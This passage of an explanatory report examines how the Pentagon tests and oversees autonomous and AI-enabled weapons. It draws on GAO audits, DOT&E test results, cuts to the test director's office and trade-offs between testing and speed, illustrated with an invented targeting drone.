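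The ICRC wants a binding agreement that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Negotiators would have to decide what "unpredictable" means before anyone could test for it. After enough trials, testers might predict quite accurately that a drone will wrongly flag about 11 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles on a certain road, but they could not say which 11. If the agreement required testers to predict individual errors, it would probably rule out any weapon that relies on a learned recogniser to choose its targets. If predicting the error rate were enough, the drone might pass, and negotiators would then have to decide whether 11 is too many.

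## What tests and audits have found, and the dispute over speed

International law leaves each state to check its own weapons, so people outside defence ministries can judge how well the checks work only from published audits and test results, most of which are American. On 14 October 2026 GAO reported on how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI.

### Ten AI projects

GAO surveyed ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included AI agents and automatic target recognition, which is the job of the invented drone's recogniser. GAO's yardstick was a set of six "tenets" from a Pentagon memo of 2021, which stress department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report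 shows*, an NPR report, gives the most important answers:

- six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations;
- four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets;
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Identifying risks is usually a good sign, because a team that looks for them will nearly always find some. The other four projects may be safer, or their teams may not have looked for risks.

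The answers about requirements are more worrying. EconoTimes reports that the four officials said none of the requirements matched the tenets. If the drone's requirements cover range and speed but not monitoring, the maker can fulfil its contract without providing it, and testers have no monitoring requirement to verify. The "don't know" answers also suggest a gap between rules and practice, since the Pentagon's manual on AI-enabled systems tells operational testers to support monitoring once a system is in service.

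The survey is weak evidence about the Pentagon as a whole. GAO selected ten projects out of 378 reported uses of AI. Even if it had drawn them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Officials were also describing their own work. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so a few may not have had detailed requirements yet. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. GAO asked about procedures, so a project with poor paperwork could still have an accurate recogniser.

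GAO's findings on staffing are firmer because they are based on counts. The Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that shares advice between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four organisations told GAO that closer cooperation could have eased problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October.

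### The test director's latest results

Unlike GAO, which asked about procedures, the office of the Pentagon's test director (DOT&E) reports how weapons performed. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to 30 September 2025. In the table, "effective" means a unit can carry out its missions with the system, "suitable" covers reliability, safety and training, and "survivable" covers resistance to attack, including cyberattack.

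| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Of the seven systems that fell short on effectiveness, the director judged four partly effective and three not effective. Some could not complete a main mission, and others broke down too often or did badly in certain conditions.

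These numbers are too small to show that weapons are getting worse. If the earlier 53 per cent rate still held, 11 systems picked at random would include four or fewer effective ones about 20 per cent of the time. The same calculation for suitability gives about 6 per cent, so chance is a less convincing explanation for that result. But the director does not evaluate a random sample, and the mix of weapons changes from year to year.

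The totals also do not separate autonomous or AI-enabled weapons from other kinds, so they cannot show whether autonomous weapons fail more often. They are still evidence that new military equipment often falls short in realistic tests, which is a good reason not to assume that an untested drone works.

The director judged the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, about the same proportions as in earlier years. Testing fell short partly because services had fielded systems early without an operational test, because test versions differed from the fielded ones, and because ranges could not reproduce realistic conditions. In ten of the year's 28 system reports, the director lacked the data for a full verdict.

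### Separating autonomy failures from breakdowns

A low success rate does not by itself show that a weapon's autonomy is poor. The ten systems that fell short on suitability had problems with hardware and software reliability, safety and training, any of which can make a drone fail even when its recognition software is excellent.

Suppose the army flies its drone 100 times in a hot desert and records 30 failures.

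| What went wrong | Flights | What the failure is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| The electronics overheated and shut down | 9 | Cooling |
| The battery ran out before the drone reached the area | 6 | Battery, or the planned route |
| The radio link failed and the drone flew home as designed | 8 | Radio |
| The drone attacked the wrong vehicle or ignored a target in plain view | 7 | Autonomy |

The autonomy failed in seven of the 77 flights that tested it, or about 9 per cent. The other 23 failures happened before the drone could choose a target, so the overall failure rate of 30 per cent makes the autonomy look much worse than it was, while a rate of 7 per cent, which counts all 100 flights, makes it look too good. If engineers fix the cooling, battery and radio but keep the same recogniser, the army should expect about nine autonomy failures in the next 100 flights, two more than before.

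Some failures belong to more than one row. Heat can slow the processor without shutting it down, causing the drone to drop frames and miss a tank. Engineers would need temperature and timing logs to see that the recogniser did not cause the miss.

Losing the radio link can also reveal a fault in a drone's autonomy software. If a drone is designed to fly home when it loses contact but attacks a lorry instead, that software has failed.

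### Cuts to the test director's office

The office that collects much of this evidence has shrunk. On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that left the test director's office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

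GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the office's authorised civilian posts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
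| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Accounts of the staff cut differ because they are based on different counts. A drop from 94 people to 46 is a cut of about half. GAO's table shows civilian posts falling by two-thirds and then partly recovering. Military Times gives a starting point of 126 authorised civilian posts, which would make the cut about three-quarters.

Cyber assessment has regained nearly all its posts, but land warfare, which would probably oversee the army's drone, has five of its original 19. Hegseth's order also ended contractor support within seven days. The reorganisation closed a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which presumably worked more on methods for testing AI than most of the office did.

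The director's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole fall, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. The office removed others after deciding that it no longer needed to oversee them. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and abuse, reports 99 removals, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

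Even with the shorter list, each civilian post covered an average of nearly four programmes after the cuts, up from about three before, based on GAO's figures. Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for weapons outside their background, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That expertise would matter when testing a drone whose radio link the enemy will try to jam.

GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It also concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case in which this had happened. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer people is less likely to document shortfalls.

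### Money, publication and Congress

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 would cut the test director's budget by about two-thirds. Terrill puts the reduction since May 2025 at nearly 80 per cent, possibly because of a different starting point. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for defence, so a saving of $300 million would be roughly 0.03 per cent of the total. Saving money is therefore a weak reason for the cuts, and the argument that they speed up weapons delivery deserves more attention.

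Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. It gave the director's office 60 days after the 2026 spending act to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider writing oversight of middle-tier programmes into law and restoring senior rank to the office's deputy directors. Without that rank, the deputies have less standing with the generals and senior civilians who buy weapons. A legal duty to request enough money for the office has been in force since December 2025, but how much is enough is still open to dispute.

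The public also has less access to the director's findings. On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, POGO found. The Pentagon says it acted for operational security. A defence official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Terrill. That is a reasonable concern about future reports but a poor reason to remove old ones, which any foreign intelligence service could already have downloaded. POGO found that many files were still available in August to anyone who knew the address, and it has published copies. It also points to a law that requires the Pentagon to put its reports to Congress online.

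### Testing by the people who will use the weapon

If the director's office does less, soldiers could do more of the testing. In a competitive trial, they fly several makers' drones over the same ground and say which works best. They will quickly discover if a drone takes 20 minutes to launch or has a screen they can't read in sunlight.

Competitive trials measure reliability less well. Suppose one drone succeeds in 90 per cent of attacks and its rival in 80 per cent. If soldiers fly each 20 times, the worse drone has about a one in four chance of doing at least as well as the better one. A trial also only ranks the drones that enter it, so the winner might still attack too many civilian lorries to be acceptable.

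Project Agincourt moves testing into ordinary military units, which can try a drone for longer than a trial lasts, in local weather and with their own radios. But a unit preparing for war may not have anyone who can design an experiment, and it is unlikely to hold a secret set of test pictures. A drone that does well in 50 flights with one unit may have been tested on the same six training vehicles each time.

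Officials can also save time by reusing earlier test results. A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone systems allows them to reuse earlier approvals and grant interim ones. Reuse makes sense if the equipment and its surroundings are the same. If a counter-drone gun has passed its tests at one desert base, its motors probably do not need testing again at another. Near a civilian airport, though, its recogniser would encounter light aircraft and many more birds, and the desert approval would contain no evidence about how it labels them.

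An interim approval lets troops use a system while testers collect the missing evidence. It works only if testers do collect it and the approval expires if they don't. For the army's drone, the approval could cover daylight attacks in open desert for six months and require 299 recorded attacks without a failure before anyone extends it.

The Senate's draft defence act would give a new command for autonomous systems its own operational test authority. Hegseth announced a command focused on autonomous weapons in September, according to KJZZ. Testers in such a command would learn about autonomy faster than those in a general test agency that tests a learned component once a year. But they would work for the organisation whose purpose is to get autonomous weapons into service, so they would be independent of the manufacturer but much less independent of the buyer. The arrangement would be safer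 if the Pentagon's test director still approved the test plans for the riskiest weapons and received the raw data.

### Does delay cost lives?

The argument for speed is that troops without a useful weapon are also in danger. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In January 2026 he said that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Critics of Hegseth's cuts share some of the frustration with delays, and the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology.

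Whether a test saves lives overall depends on how long it takes and how likely it is to find a serious fault. Suppose the drone would save four soldiers a month, so that delaying it three months for an independent test would lead to 12 deaths. Suppose also that a serious hidden fault would kill 30 people before anyone corrected it, and that the test would find the fault in time for the maker to fix it. The test then saves lives overall if the chance of such a fault is above 40 per cent. If the test takes one month, that threshold falls to about 13 per cent.

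Seven of the 11 systems assessed for effectiveness in the director's annual report fell short, which is a reason not to be too confident that an untested drone would save the four soldiers a month. The report does not give the chance of a fault that kills people.

It is also unclear how much delay the director causes. In fiscal 2025, the office refused only two of about 117 documents, one test plan and one overall test strategy, both for lack of money to validate simulations. It often approved documents with conditions, and the negotiations may have taken time that these totals do not reflect. Waits of up to 18 months for an Army range look like a bigger problem, and cutting the director's staff does not shorten them.

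Some delays could be removed without losing any evidence. CNAS recommends changing test-safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because the failure of an uncrewed aircraft poses a different risk to people than the failure of a piloted one. The army could then fly more trials in the same time. The Pentagon also treats care and speed as compatible, since it adopted its responsible-AI approach partly to help troops start using AI faster.

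### Combat as a test

Combat tests weapons against an enemy who is trying to survive, a condition no test range can fully reproduce. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs on underground nuclear sites in Iran. The test director reported that the bombs had guided accurately and functioned as intended, and the director's office then removed the weapon from its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*.

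That is evidence, but 14 successes support a claim of only about 81 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, even if each drop counts as an independent trial. The bomb's task was also easier than the drone's. Planners had chosen the aimpoints, so the raid tested only whether the bombs reached them. It did not test whether the weapon could tell a tank from a bus.

Combat results are much harder to score when a drone picks its own targets. The drone destroys itself, jamming may block its last pictures, and the wreck may lie behind enemy lines. An operator who sees a burning vehicle may reasonably record a success when the drone has hit a civilian lorry. Tanks that the drone flew over but failed to detect will usually not appear in the record. On a test range, testers can identify both kinds of error because they know what every vehicle is and where it was.

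Troops are good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If the drone fails in one of every five attacks at dusk, a unit that makes ten dusk attacks has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. But if one attack in 200 hits a civilian vehicle, as in the earlier fleet example, a unit that makes 50 attacks has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake. Units that do see one may well blame bad luck or a careless operator.

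The incident repository in the Senate draft would pool reports from all the units, making the pattern easier to spot. It would still depend on crews recognising and reporting their mistakes, and they could do so only after the civilians had been killed.

### The price of a late discovery

The test director's annual report says that shortfalls are "significantly cheaper and easier to mitigate" early in development. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems likewise says that early testing should avoid costly rework. Both documents come from officials responsible for testing, and neither passage gives a figure, but the claim is plausible for hardware. Suppose the drone needs a faster processor, which costs an extra $400 per drone to fit in the factory or $1,500 to fit after delivery. For a fleet of 1,000, the change would cost $400,000 in the factory or $1.5 million after delivery.

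The claim is weaker for the recogniser, because the maker can send a better version to every drone at little more cost in the second year than in the first. The main drawbacks of finding a recogniser fault late are the harm it does in the meantime and the testing that the new version needs.

The argument from cost also does not favour every independent test, because an operational test just before full production is a late point to discover that the processor is too slow. Carroll Quade, the acting test director who signed the annual report, wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the traditional divisions between the manufacturer's, developmental and operational testing, partly so that testers find faults sooner. This could work well for a drone whose software changes every month. But in a shared test, the developer may choose the conditions and leave everyone else to analyse the results.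 The army's test agency could join from the first prototype and still control the secret test pictures, the choice of some trials and the final report.
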